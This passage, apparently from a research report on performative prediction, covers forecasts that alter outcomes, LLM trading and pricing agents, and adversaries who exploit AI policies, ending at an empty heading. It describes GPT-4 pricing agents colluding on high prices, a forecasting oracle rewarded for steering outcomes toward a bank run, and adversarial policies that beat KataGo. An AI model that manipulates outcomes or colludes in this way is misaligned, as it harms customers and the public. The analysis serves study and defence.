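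When the published forecast is 50%, telling a rate of 51% from one of 49% with 95% confidence takes roughly 6,800 observations. Several hundred would be enough with a forecast near 0 or 1. But for any fixed number of observations n, the gap can be made smaller in the proof, in proportion to 1/n, so that the developer can't reliably distinguish the environments with any choice of forecasts.

This is a worst-case result, so useful sets may still be possible in some environments with a strong response. In the previous section's example with r = −1.2, an analyst who knew the response was a straight line could find the equilibrium by measuring the average outcome under two different forecasts.

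The result also holds only at equilibrium. A developer who published 99% and never retrained would see "yes" at least 98% of the time in both environments, so the set "yes" would be informative and valid. But in the downward environment, each retraining would lower the forecast by one point, and the ninth retraining would bring coverage below 90%.

This result is consistent with Perdomo's theorem, even though the theorem requires no limit on sensitivity. In both of these environments, every published probability is within one point of the truth, so calibration is easy, but it doesn't indicate whether retraining leads to 99% or to 1%. Mahrous and Di Pietro add that calibration concerns the accuracy of probabilities and doesn't determine which outcomes a prediction set can safely leave out.

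### How much more data feedback requires

If L is below 1, informative coverage at equilibrium is possible, but it takes more data. Suppose the probability of "yes" is a + Lθ, where θ is the forecast and a is unknown. At equilibrium the forecast equals the true probability, so θ = a/(1 − L). With L = 0.9 and a = 0.05, the equilibrium is 50%. If a were 0.051, it would be 51%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in a becomes an error of 1 point at equilibrium.

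Feedback multiplies the error by 1/(1 − L). Statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so compensating takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, no procedure that always gives informative sets can use less data in the worst case. One of their methods achieves this rate if the loss is smooth and strongly convex with similar values of β and γ. A more general method needs up to 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data.

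| Sensitivity L | Data multiplier, best possible | Data multiplier, general method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.7 | about 11 | about 37 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 |

These multipliers describe how the data requirement grows but don't give exact sample sizes. In a simulation with L between 0 and 0.7, Mahrous and Di Pietro looked for the sample size at which coverage fell short of its target by less than two percentage points. The formula they fitted to the results implies about 2.6 times as much data at L = 0.5 as with no feedback, and about 6.3 times at L = 0.7. The increase is smaller than in the table because part of the fitted requirement doesn't depend on L.

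They illustrate sensitivity with a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff. Scores run from 0 to 1, and getting a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by λ. Moving the cutoff affects only applicants with scores between the old and new values. If B is the highest density of applicants at any score, the sensitivity L is λB. If a loan raises the risk of default by 10 percentage points and applicants near the cutoff are three times as dense as under an even spread of scores, L is 0.3. If the loan raises the risk by 30 points instead, L is 0.9.

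The example also shows a problem with treating L = 1 as a universal threshold, which is that L depends on the units of the score. If the bank measured scores from 0 to 1,000, the density B and therefore L would be a thousand times smaller, even though the borrowers were the same. In the two-environment proof, a sensitivity of 1 has a clear meaning because the model and the outcome are both probabilities. To give it a similar meaning, a bank would have to choose a scale on which changes in its cutoff are comparable with changes in its borrowers' behaviour.

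Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments. If L is 1 or more, they recommend limiting how strongly the model affects decisions, since more data would not help. Their guarantee, when it holds, is an average over the whole population. Coverage of 90% could mean 95% for nine-tenths of drivers and 45% for the remaining tenth, who might be the ones most exposed to harm.

### What a pilot reveals about everyone else

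A pilot provides data only from its participants. Rodemann and colleagues derived bounds on how much worse a model could do in the whole population than in its sample. The bounds cover the worst case described in the previous section, in which predictions come true in the sample but the wider population makes them false.

Part of the bound comes from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the predictions, and a larger sample doesn't reduce this part if that share stays the same. If reactions are strong enough, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of times the developer retrains on the altered sample.

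Rodemann and colleagues illustrated this with German labour-market records, imagining that job centres offer training to people whom a model predicts will stay unemployed. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature 14 days later. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's error, measured in log loss, would be at most 0.30 higher in the population than in the sample, and reactions account for 0.29 of that margin.

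A bound of 0.30 is loose because it allows for such a wide range of reactions. For comparison, always guessing 50% would give a loss of 0.69. The example is only an illustration, since the historical records don't show what any model predicted or whether a prediction caused the changes.

Helping people conflicts with learning from them, because the more people in its sample a job centre helps, the less it can learn from its data about people elsewhere. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the initial model, trained before anyone reacted, and using later data from the sample only to estimate how many people in the population will react. This estimate assumes the sample is representative, but volunteers in a pilot city may be more willing than other drivers to trust an app, or more eager to test its limits.

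### When several forecasts would come true

Some environments have several self-consistent forecasts, each of which would be correct if published. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the true probability becomes

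f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. If the newspaper starts at 55% and keeps replacing its forecast with the resulting probability, the next figure is 53.8%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10%. If it starts at 65%, the next figure is 66%, and they settle at 90%. The bank's fate depends on the newspaper's first forecast, but its later forecasts would be equally accurate in both cases.

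Forecasters are often rewarded with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score for reporting one's true beliefs, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule, the quadratic score, is twice the probability assigned to what actually happened, minus p² + (1 − p)². Applied to the bank, it gives these results:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
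|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

An honest forecast of 10% gets the same score as an honest forecast of 90%, although the bank is much safer in the first case. A forecaster scores highest by steering the outcome, as described in the previous section, and announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement makes a run about 95% likely.

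Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem also arises with other scores and in other settings. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. For events with two possible outcomes and a limited response to the forecast, they can design a score whose best forecast is as close to self-consistent as they want. They also proved that no score can do this in general for three or more outcomes.

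An "oracle AI" is a proposed kind of system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy could still give it a reason to influence the world. Training it to fit the outcomes of earlier forecasts, without rewarding it for influencing those outcomes, leads to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts, but doesn't determine which such forecast it will give.

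Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who all choose their best actions based on a public, calibrated forecast of play. The forecasts are often close to some Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing course alone. A game can have several equilibria, and calibration doesn't make the least harmful one more likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could use a self-consistent forecaster only where there is exactly one self-consistent forecast and its result is desirable. The system could instead choose self-consistent forecasts that lead to good outcomes over those that lead to bad ones. It would then need a measure of which outcomes are good, and its choice of forecast would be a decision about the bank's future.

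### Harm estimates that trigger precautions

People publish estimates of harm partly to get others to prevent it, so a successful warning looks wrong afterwards. Suppose a regulator orders extra precautions at a chemical plant whenever the published probability of a serious accident in the coming year is at least 5%. The true probability is 10% without the precautions and 1% with them.

As with the strike, no single forecast is right. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the regulator acts and the probability falls to 1%. If the forecaster publishes 1%, the regulator does nothing and the probability is 10%. A forecaster could pass a coarse calibration test by publishing slightly under 5% in four years out of nine and exactly 5% in the others, because accidents would then happen in 5% of years on average. But the plant would go without precautions in those four years. Publishing 5% every year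 would be much safer because it would keep the risk at 1%, even though the forecast would overstate that risk fivefold.

An upper bound on harm is easier to get right than a forecast. If g(b) is the true probability of harm after people have reacted to a published figure b, then b is a valid bound whenever g(b) ≤ b, but a correct forecast only when g(b) = b. At this plant, any bound of 5% or more is valid because it triggers the precautions. A bound of 3% is invalid because the regulator would then omit the precautions, and the probability of harm would be 10%.

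The most dangerous mistake here would be to publish a bound of 1%. Engineers who had observed the plant only in years with precautions could have excellent data for that figure, but publishing it would end the precautions that made it true.

The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both numbers, 10% without precautions and 1% with them. Each stays correct whatever the regulator decides, as long as publication affects accidents only through that decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses how to score such forecasts. One method is to apply an ordinary proper scoring rule to the forecast for whichever action people take. A forecaster scored this way has nothing to gain by misreporting if the forecast doesn't influence which action people choose.

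The score does not test the forecast for the action not taken. If the regulator always orders precautions, nobody learns from this plant whether the 10% figure was right, and a forecaster could exaggerate it without losing points. Evidence for the figure would have to come from comparable plants that operated without precautions, or from a model of how accidents happen.

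## Markets that adapt to AI systems

A trader who finds a reliable pattern in share prices makes money by trading on it, and the trades weaken the pattern. Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $102, but because many investors read slowly, the price first jumps only to $101 and takes two days to reach $102. A fast reader can buy at $101 and sell at $102. As more traders do this, they bid up the first price until the remaining rise just covers the cost of trading. If buying and selling a share costs 10 cents in total, the price soon jumps straight to about $101.90. The forecast that shares rise by about 1% in the two days after good news was accurate only until these traders arrived.

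However, the price still ends at $102. Competition removed the delay without changing the effect of the news, so a forecast of where the price will settle is as accurate as before.

### Published predictors of stock returns

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had reported to predict stock returns, such as a company's size or the recent rise in its share price. For most characteristics, they formed portfolios by buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. Over the periods the original papers covered, these portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month.

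A predictor can weaken after publication for two reasons. The pattern may have been a coincidence, since researchers who search through enough data will find some, or it may have been real, and traders who read the paper competed the profit away. To separate the two, McLean and Pontiff used the period between the end of a paper's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months. During that period, coincidental patterns have already disappeared, but most traders haven't yet heard of the real ones.

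Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and the paper's publication than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff estimate that traders learning from the paper caused the difference, which is 32% of the original return. They treat this estimate as a minimum because some traders read drafts before publication and may have caused part of the first 26%.

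McLean and Pontiff found that predictors' returns still fell by 53% after publication when they compared predictors within the same month. This comparison removes any general decline in returns that decades of falling trading costs could have caused. They also found that trading in the affected stocks increased after publication, and that the remaining returns were lower where the stocks were cheap to trade.

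The decay was slow and partial. Returns stayed at about the level of the later part of the gap for the first two years after publication and fell further only in the third and fourth, although estimates for single years are noisy. On average, 42% of the original return remained. Some of this may be a reward for bearing risk, which investors have no reason to trade away, and some may cost too much to exploit.

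The percentages make the split between luck and learning look more certain than it is. According to *Academic Papers*, a page summarising the investment firm CFM's research, the loss of risk-adjusted performance is 5 percentage points greater for each later year of publication. Investors putting more money into new findings would explain this, but so would researchers testing more candidates before they find one to publish.

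### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

Language models can read every headline within seconds, so they should shorten the delay in the $102 example. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 US companies were good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the price changes that followed.

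A portfolio that, at the market's opening, bought stocks with good overnight news and sold short those with bad news gained 0.34% on the first day and 0.19% on the second, before trading costs. After the second day, the headlines no longer predicted returns. The profit came mostly from small companies and bad news.

The strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of its returns) fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this decline "suggestive evidence" that the spread of language models made prices more efficient.

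The timing fits only partly. More than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT launched only in November 2022, although Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that hedge funds and other asset managers were already adopting generative AI that year. The first and last figures also cover only one quarter and five months, so by a standard approximation these Sharpe ratios have standard errors of about 2 and 1.5. The decline as a whole is probably real, but the data can't establish its exact path or cause.

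More recent work finds even less profit. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi and Parvini (2026) tested models that read news about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They measured success by the information coefficient, the correlation between a model's predictions and the returns that followed. Their own model, fine-tuned on data from 2024 and 2025, scored 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters. In a blinded test on January to July 2026, it scored 0.020, which is hard to distinguish from zero. None of their preregistered strategies survived trading costs and a correction for testing several strategies.

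Three commercial models in the same test predicted the overnight price change, with coefficients of 0.074 to 0.077, but not the change after the market opened. Their output reflected the news well enough, but other traders had already acted on it. This doesn't prove that language models made prices react faster, since Lopez-Lira and Tang had already found that large companies' share prices reacted to news with little delay.

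Memorisation can also make a language model's trading profits vanish on new data, even if no other trader has adapted. A model tested on a past year may have learned in training how that year turned out. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested trading agents on 56 large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Buying before every earnings announcement gained 0.18% per announcement after costs, almost all of it in 2020. The agents mostly made the same bet, and none beat the simple controls.

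*Trading with the Devil* (2025) retrained TimesFM, a general forecasting model, every week on the latest 12 months of data and found a slower decline. The model's Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025 despite the retraining, with no sudden change when its developers published either version. The paper attributes the decline to the market gradually absorbing such signals, but without a break at publication, it could have many other causes.

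### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976. A relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's expectations change when the policy does. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. While everyone expects 2% inflation, years with 4% inflation have 4% unemployment. A government that sees these data might aim for 4% inflation every year, hoping to keep unemployment at 4%. But once workers and firms expect 4% inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5%. Inflation no longer predicts unemployment, though unexpected inflation still lowers it. An economist could have predicted the failure, but only by knowing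 how people form their expectations.

A test of a trading strategy on historical prices estimates what the strategy would have earned in a market where nobody was using it, but deploying the strategy changes that market. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how trading signals fade as a result. In this model, a signal fades at a natural rate θ, and AI trading adds a rate δ. If the effect of trades on prices is held fixed, δ is proportional to both the share of investors using AI and the correlation between their signals.

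If a signal decays at a constant total rate, its half-life is ln 2/(θ + δ), where θ is the decay rate without AI traders and δ is the rate AI trading adds. If θ is 0.1 per month, the half-life is 6.9 months without AI traders and 3.5 months if AI trading adds another 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and Meng's model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how fast any real signal fades. But it implies that a developer can't work out how long a signal will last from its history alone. The developer also has to forecast how many competitors will adopt similar models, and whether those models, trained on the same data, will make the same trades.

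### Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices

Adaptation can also lead to an outcome that is stable, easy to forecast and bad for customers. Emilio Calvano and co-authors showed this in 2020 with simulated firms that set prices using Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they were not programmed to cooperate.

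Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) reused Calvano's simulated market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make, and customers choose between them or buy nothing, depending on the prices. The table gives the profits per 100 potential customers, calculated from the market's demand formula.

| Prices | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
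|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts its price to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

At the competitive price, neither firm would earn more by changing its price alone for one period. At the monopoly price, a firm gains 7.5 by undercutting its rival. But if the rival starts a price war that lowers both prices to 1.47, the firm earns 11.4 less in each period of the war than if it had left its price alone. A firm that expects retaliation therefore does best to keep its price high. Calvano's algorithms learned such strategies, punishing a price cut with several periods of low prices and gradually easing the punishment.

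Some economists doubted that firms would use Q-learning to set prices, because it needs a long and costly training period and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models are already trained. Fish and colleagues gave each firm a GPT-4 agent and told it in plain language to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and the instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation.

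The experiment had 42 runs of 300 periods each. Half used a prompt that repeated the goal of profit, and half used one that pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices and profits above the competitive level. The first prompt led to significantly higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the most the two firms could have earned together. Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

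To find out why, they searched the agents' written plans for mentions of price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned one, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. They then rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which led the agents to set substantially higher prices. Concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, but it is unclear how much of the original effect it explains, because the agents rarely mentioned it.

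These results matter for testing before deployment. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it performed best as a monopolist facing only a fixed demand curve. That test measures pricing competence, but it can't be used to predict how two such agents will affect each other's customers. A small change in wording can also change the outcome, so results from one prompt are a poor guide to results from another.

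The agents can restrict competition without setting prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models, acting as firms, chose how much of several goods to produce. Firms with a lasting memory divided the markets between them by specialising, without communicating directly.

The theoretical paper *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* suggests why such arrangements might last. In its model, every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model, and each agent learns only from the results of its own choices. The agents eventually predict these results almost perfectly and stop trying alternatives, including some that would be more profitable. Their forecasts about untried options can stay wrong because the agents never test them. Human managers also have little reason to intervene if profits are high.

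### Markets made up of language models

Economists have long run markets in laboratories, where they know what each good is worth and can measure how far prices differ from that value. Researchers can replace the human participants with language models to test whether the models remove mispricing as efficiently as the mechanism at the start of this section requires.

The evidence so far is mixed at best. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when their offers meet. The models did not always reach the competitive price, and they converged less well than people do.

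In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded an asset with each other for 20 rounds. The price rose above the asset's fundamental value in the early rounds and later fell back, as in a typical bubble and crash. This happened whether the traders were all the same model or different models. Trading was heaviest around the peak, so the extra trading did not keep the price close to fundamental value.

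A pattern fades only if some traders notice it and bet against it. If a market is full of similar agents that all expect prices to keep rising, their trades can strengthen the pattern for a while. All the traders in both experiments were AI agents, so the results don't show whether human traders would have profited from the bubbles and shortened them.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US stock market has also moved against an automated program within minutes, long before anyone could study the program and adapt to it. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed the trades of more than 15,000 accounts in *The Flash Crash*, covering the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500.

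At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the E-mini was back near its earlier level by 3:08. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before.

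The 9% rule looks cautious if the program's selling doesn't affect volume. Over the previous three days, traders had exchanged about 2.4 million contracts a day, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. It actually sold about 2,700 a minute. Markets were already turbulent that day, so the program didn't cause all of the extra volume. But some of the trading came from intermediaries and arbitrageurs passing on contracts that the program had sold, and because the rule tied the program's sales to total volume, that trading made it sell faster.

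High-frequency traders, who buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long, were an obvious possible cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts and found that the statistical relation between changes in their holdings and in prices was the same during the crash as before it. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, either on ordinary days or on 6 May. They sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause, while prices were still falling. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

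The fastest traders behaved as they had in the preceding days, but prices collapsed because the order was far larger than any they had absorbed in that time. A forecast based on those days would have failed even though it described these traders correctly. The Lucas critique concerns a different failure, in which past relations break when policy changes.

### How long a forecast lasts in a market

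A market can absorb a piece of news much faster than it adapts to a strategy for trading on news. The headlines in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study lost their value in about two days, but the strategy of trading on them kept some value for more than two years. Academic predictors lasted even longer. The weekly retraining of TimesFM suggests that a developer can keep a model up to date with fresh news and still lose out when the market adapts to its strategy.

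Most quantities that stay predictable are ones that nobody profits from changing. GPT-4 correctly predicted the direction of the market's first reaction to overnight news on 93% of days, because faster trading makes that reaction happen sooner but doesn't reverse it. Trading costs also limit how much of a known pattern competition will remove, so patterns in small, rarely traded stocks tend to survive.

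Limits on what traders can hold are also predictable, and they can be more useful for safety than a price forecast. In the days before the crash, high-frequency traders and other intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Someone who knew this could have seen that these traders would not absorb an order to sell 75,000, without predicting how any of them would trade. Knowing the limit would not have been enough to calculate how far prices would fall, which depended on how quickly other buyers stepped in.

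## Adversaries who know the AI's policy

An intruder has good reason to study a guard before trying to get past, whereas traders in the 2010 crash reacted to the selling program without having studied it.

Suppose an AI system sends one guard to either gate A or gate B each day. Attempts at the guarded gate always fail. At gate A, an attempt always succeeds if the guard is away. Gate B has a fence, which stops half the attempts when the guard is away. Past intruders chose A 90% of the time. If the AI guards A every day, all of those attempts fail, and half of the remaining 10% succeed at B. The records therefore predict a harm probability of 5% per attempt. But an intruder who learns that the guard never leaves A will go to B and get in half the time, so harm rises to 50%. (All the numbers for the gates are illustrative.)

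More records of the same kind would not have fixed the prediction, as with the million safe miles. The 5% figure is correct for a group of intruders who mostly go to A, but an intruder who has studied the guard isn't a random member of that group.

The records did contain a warning, because about half of the attempts at gate B succeeded. An auditor who looked at the success rate for the worst gate instead of the average would have noticed this. This check only works if past intruders have tried every option, which is realistic for two gates but not for a complicated system.

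### Best response, commitment and exploitability

The intruder who switches to B is playing a best response, like the loan applicants who change their features to suit a bank's classifier. Game theorists call the AI's position commitment, meaning that its policy is fixed first and the others respond to it. Software is often in this position, since attackers can take their time working out a response after its developer releases it. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard measure of commitment's value, the Stackelberg value, which is the best payoff a player can secure by committing to a policy when the others will best respond to it.

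A policy's exploitability is its expected harm against a best-responding opponent minus the minimax value, the lowest expected harm that any policy can guarantee. For the two gates the minimax value is one in three, as a later section shows, so guarding A every day has an exploitability of about 17 percentage points. But *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out that an unexploitable strategy gives up whatever a player could have won from a weak opponent who never adapts. Against the past intruders, the policy that guarantees 33% would do 28 points worse than guarding A every day.

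Commitment can also help the defender. Suppose an intruder loses as much by being caught as he gains by getting in, so that an attempt with less than a 50% chance of success isn't worth making. If the AI openly guards A on 90% of days and B on 10%, an intruder's chance of success is 10% at A and 45% at B, so a rational intruder won't try either.

But this requires knowing how much intruders fear being caught, and experience may not reveal it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied repeated games between two players who both plan for the long term, only one of whom knows the game perfectly. In some of these games, the less informed player can't reach her Stackelberg value at any equilibrium of the kind they study. Either the informed player's actions never reveal enough, or the informed player would have acted differently from the start if the less informed player were going to exploit what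 those actions reveal.

### The adversary that beat KataGo

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly if a game is small enough. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming, and warns that scoring agents against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for an exact calculation. Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat one particular Go program. If it succeeds, its results give a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

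Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run the network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

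The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. So they trained a second adversary against that program, and it found a different weakness.

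The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at this setting. When KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

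A perfect player that took each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo won fewer than 3% of its games at the 4,096-step setting. If the test split colours evenly, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 47 percentage points.

Training this adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 GPU, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, revised this to 10% using a higher estimate of KataGo's training computing.

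The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It also does much worse against programs it wasn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against the superhuman programs Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which is also superhuman. But a weak player should win essentially none of these games, and people can use the adversary's strategy against other programs much more successfully than it does. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several more Go programs.

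### Three defences

KataGo's developer then trained the program against the trick. From December 2022, 0.08% of its training games started from hand-made ring positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against defended versions of KataGo. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps, still by capturing rings.

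Tseng and colleagues tested whether more thorough defences would withstand attack. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had received up to 1.4 years of training on ring positions. They also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo.

As their last defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board starting from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the new program plays at the level of top humans when given 32,768 search steps per move.

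The table shows how retrained adversaries fared. The last column counts all the computing behind each adversary, including earlier versions it was built from.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
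| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleading because the new program was trained for only 563 GPU-days, and most of the compute counted for its adversary went into training the original attack. Adapting that attack to the new program took about 400 GPU-days.

The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained with 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games against the arms-race version at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could take an impractical amount of computing. The arms race also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, where the undefended 2022 version beat the final defended version in 66% of games.

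Each defence worked well against the attacks it was built for. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them. This would favour the defender if there were only a few attacks to find, but the defender's final version still lost to new variants of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues note that the variants look much alike to humans and are equally easy to defend against. An amateur defends by capturing the small group inside the ring first. KataGo learned to handle particular rings, and that skill didn't carry over smoothly to others.

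Another adversary exploited a weakness that didn't involve rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking back what it had lost. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Developers of language models face the same problem with published defences, so *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tests its defence against both a fixed set of attacks and attacks adapted to that defence.

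### What ordinary play measures

In July 2026, after months of studying KataGo, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered even one win a success, and that some analysts had thought a human might need a six-stone head start. Before the match, Shin said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

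The best human needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, while a less accomplished player who knew the ring trick could give an earlier version a nine-stone handicap and still win. Skill ratings can't represent this because they place all players on a single scale, where if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Here the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary.

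A rating summarises results against the opponents a program has met. KataGo has been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have played against it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had previously exploited these weaknesses. KataGo's training has a similar gap, because it learned mostly by playing against itself. Idealised versions of such self-play converge in theory to an unexploitable strategy, but a program that never builds rings to trap its opponent gets little practice in escaping them. Because changing the network type did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause.

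A high rating is still evidence of how well an AI plays against ordinary opponents. Someone who wants a practice partner can rely on KataGo's rating, since practice games resemble the games the rating is based on. But a harm bound that has to cover people who look for weaknesses needs evidence from actual searches for weaknesses. Even then, a failed search may only mean that the searchers gave up too early.

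### What the adversary knows

An intruder who "knows the policy" may know only where the guard stood on past days, or may know the probabilities the AI uses to choose each day's gate. The most dangerous intruder knows where the guard is today. The table gives the probability of harm per attempt for three guarding policies.

| Guarding policy | Past intruders | Intruder who knows the probabilities | Intruder who knows today's gate |
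|---|---|---|---|
| A every day | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| A on 90% of days, B on 10% | 13.5% | 45% | 55% |
| Each gate on half the days | 47.5% | 50% | 75% |

Guarding B occasionally helps slightly against an intruder who knows only the probabilities. It makes things worse against one who knows which gate is guarded that day, because whenever the guard is at B, the unfenced gate A is unguarded. So randomising helps only if the intruder can't learn the day's choice in time to react. A guard who stands at one gate all day from eight in the morning reveals the choice to anyone who drives past at nine.

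The Go experiments show how much an adversary can gain from predicting the AI more accurately. The adversary that relied on early passing had trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched eight steps per move, this adversary won 15% of games if it predicted KataGo's moves from the network alone, and 88% if it also simulated KataGo's search, which is close to knowing the next move. Searching further ahead with the network-only prediction did not help. But when KataGo searched 16 steps per move, the adversary won only 8% of games even with the full simulation.

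### How long secrecy lasts

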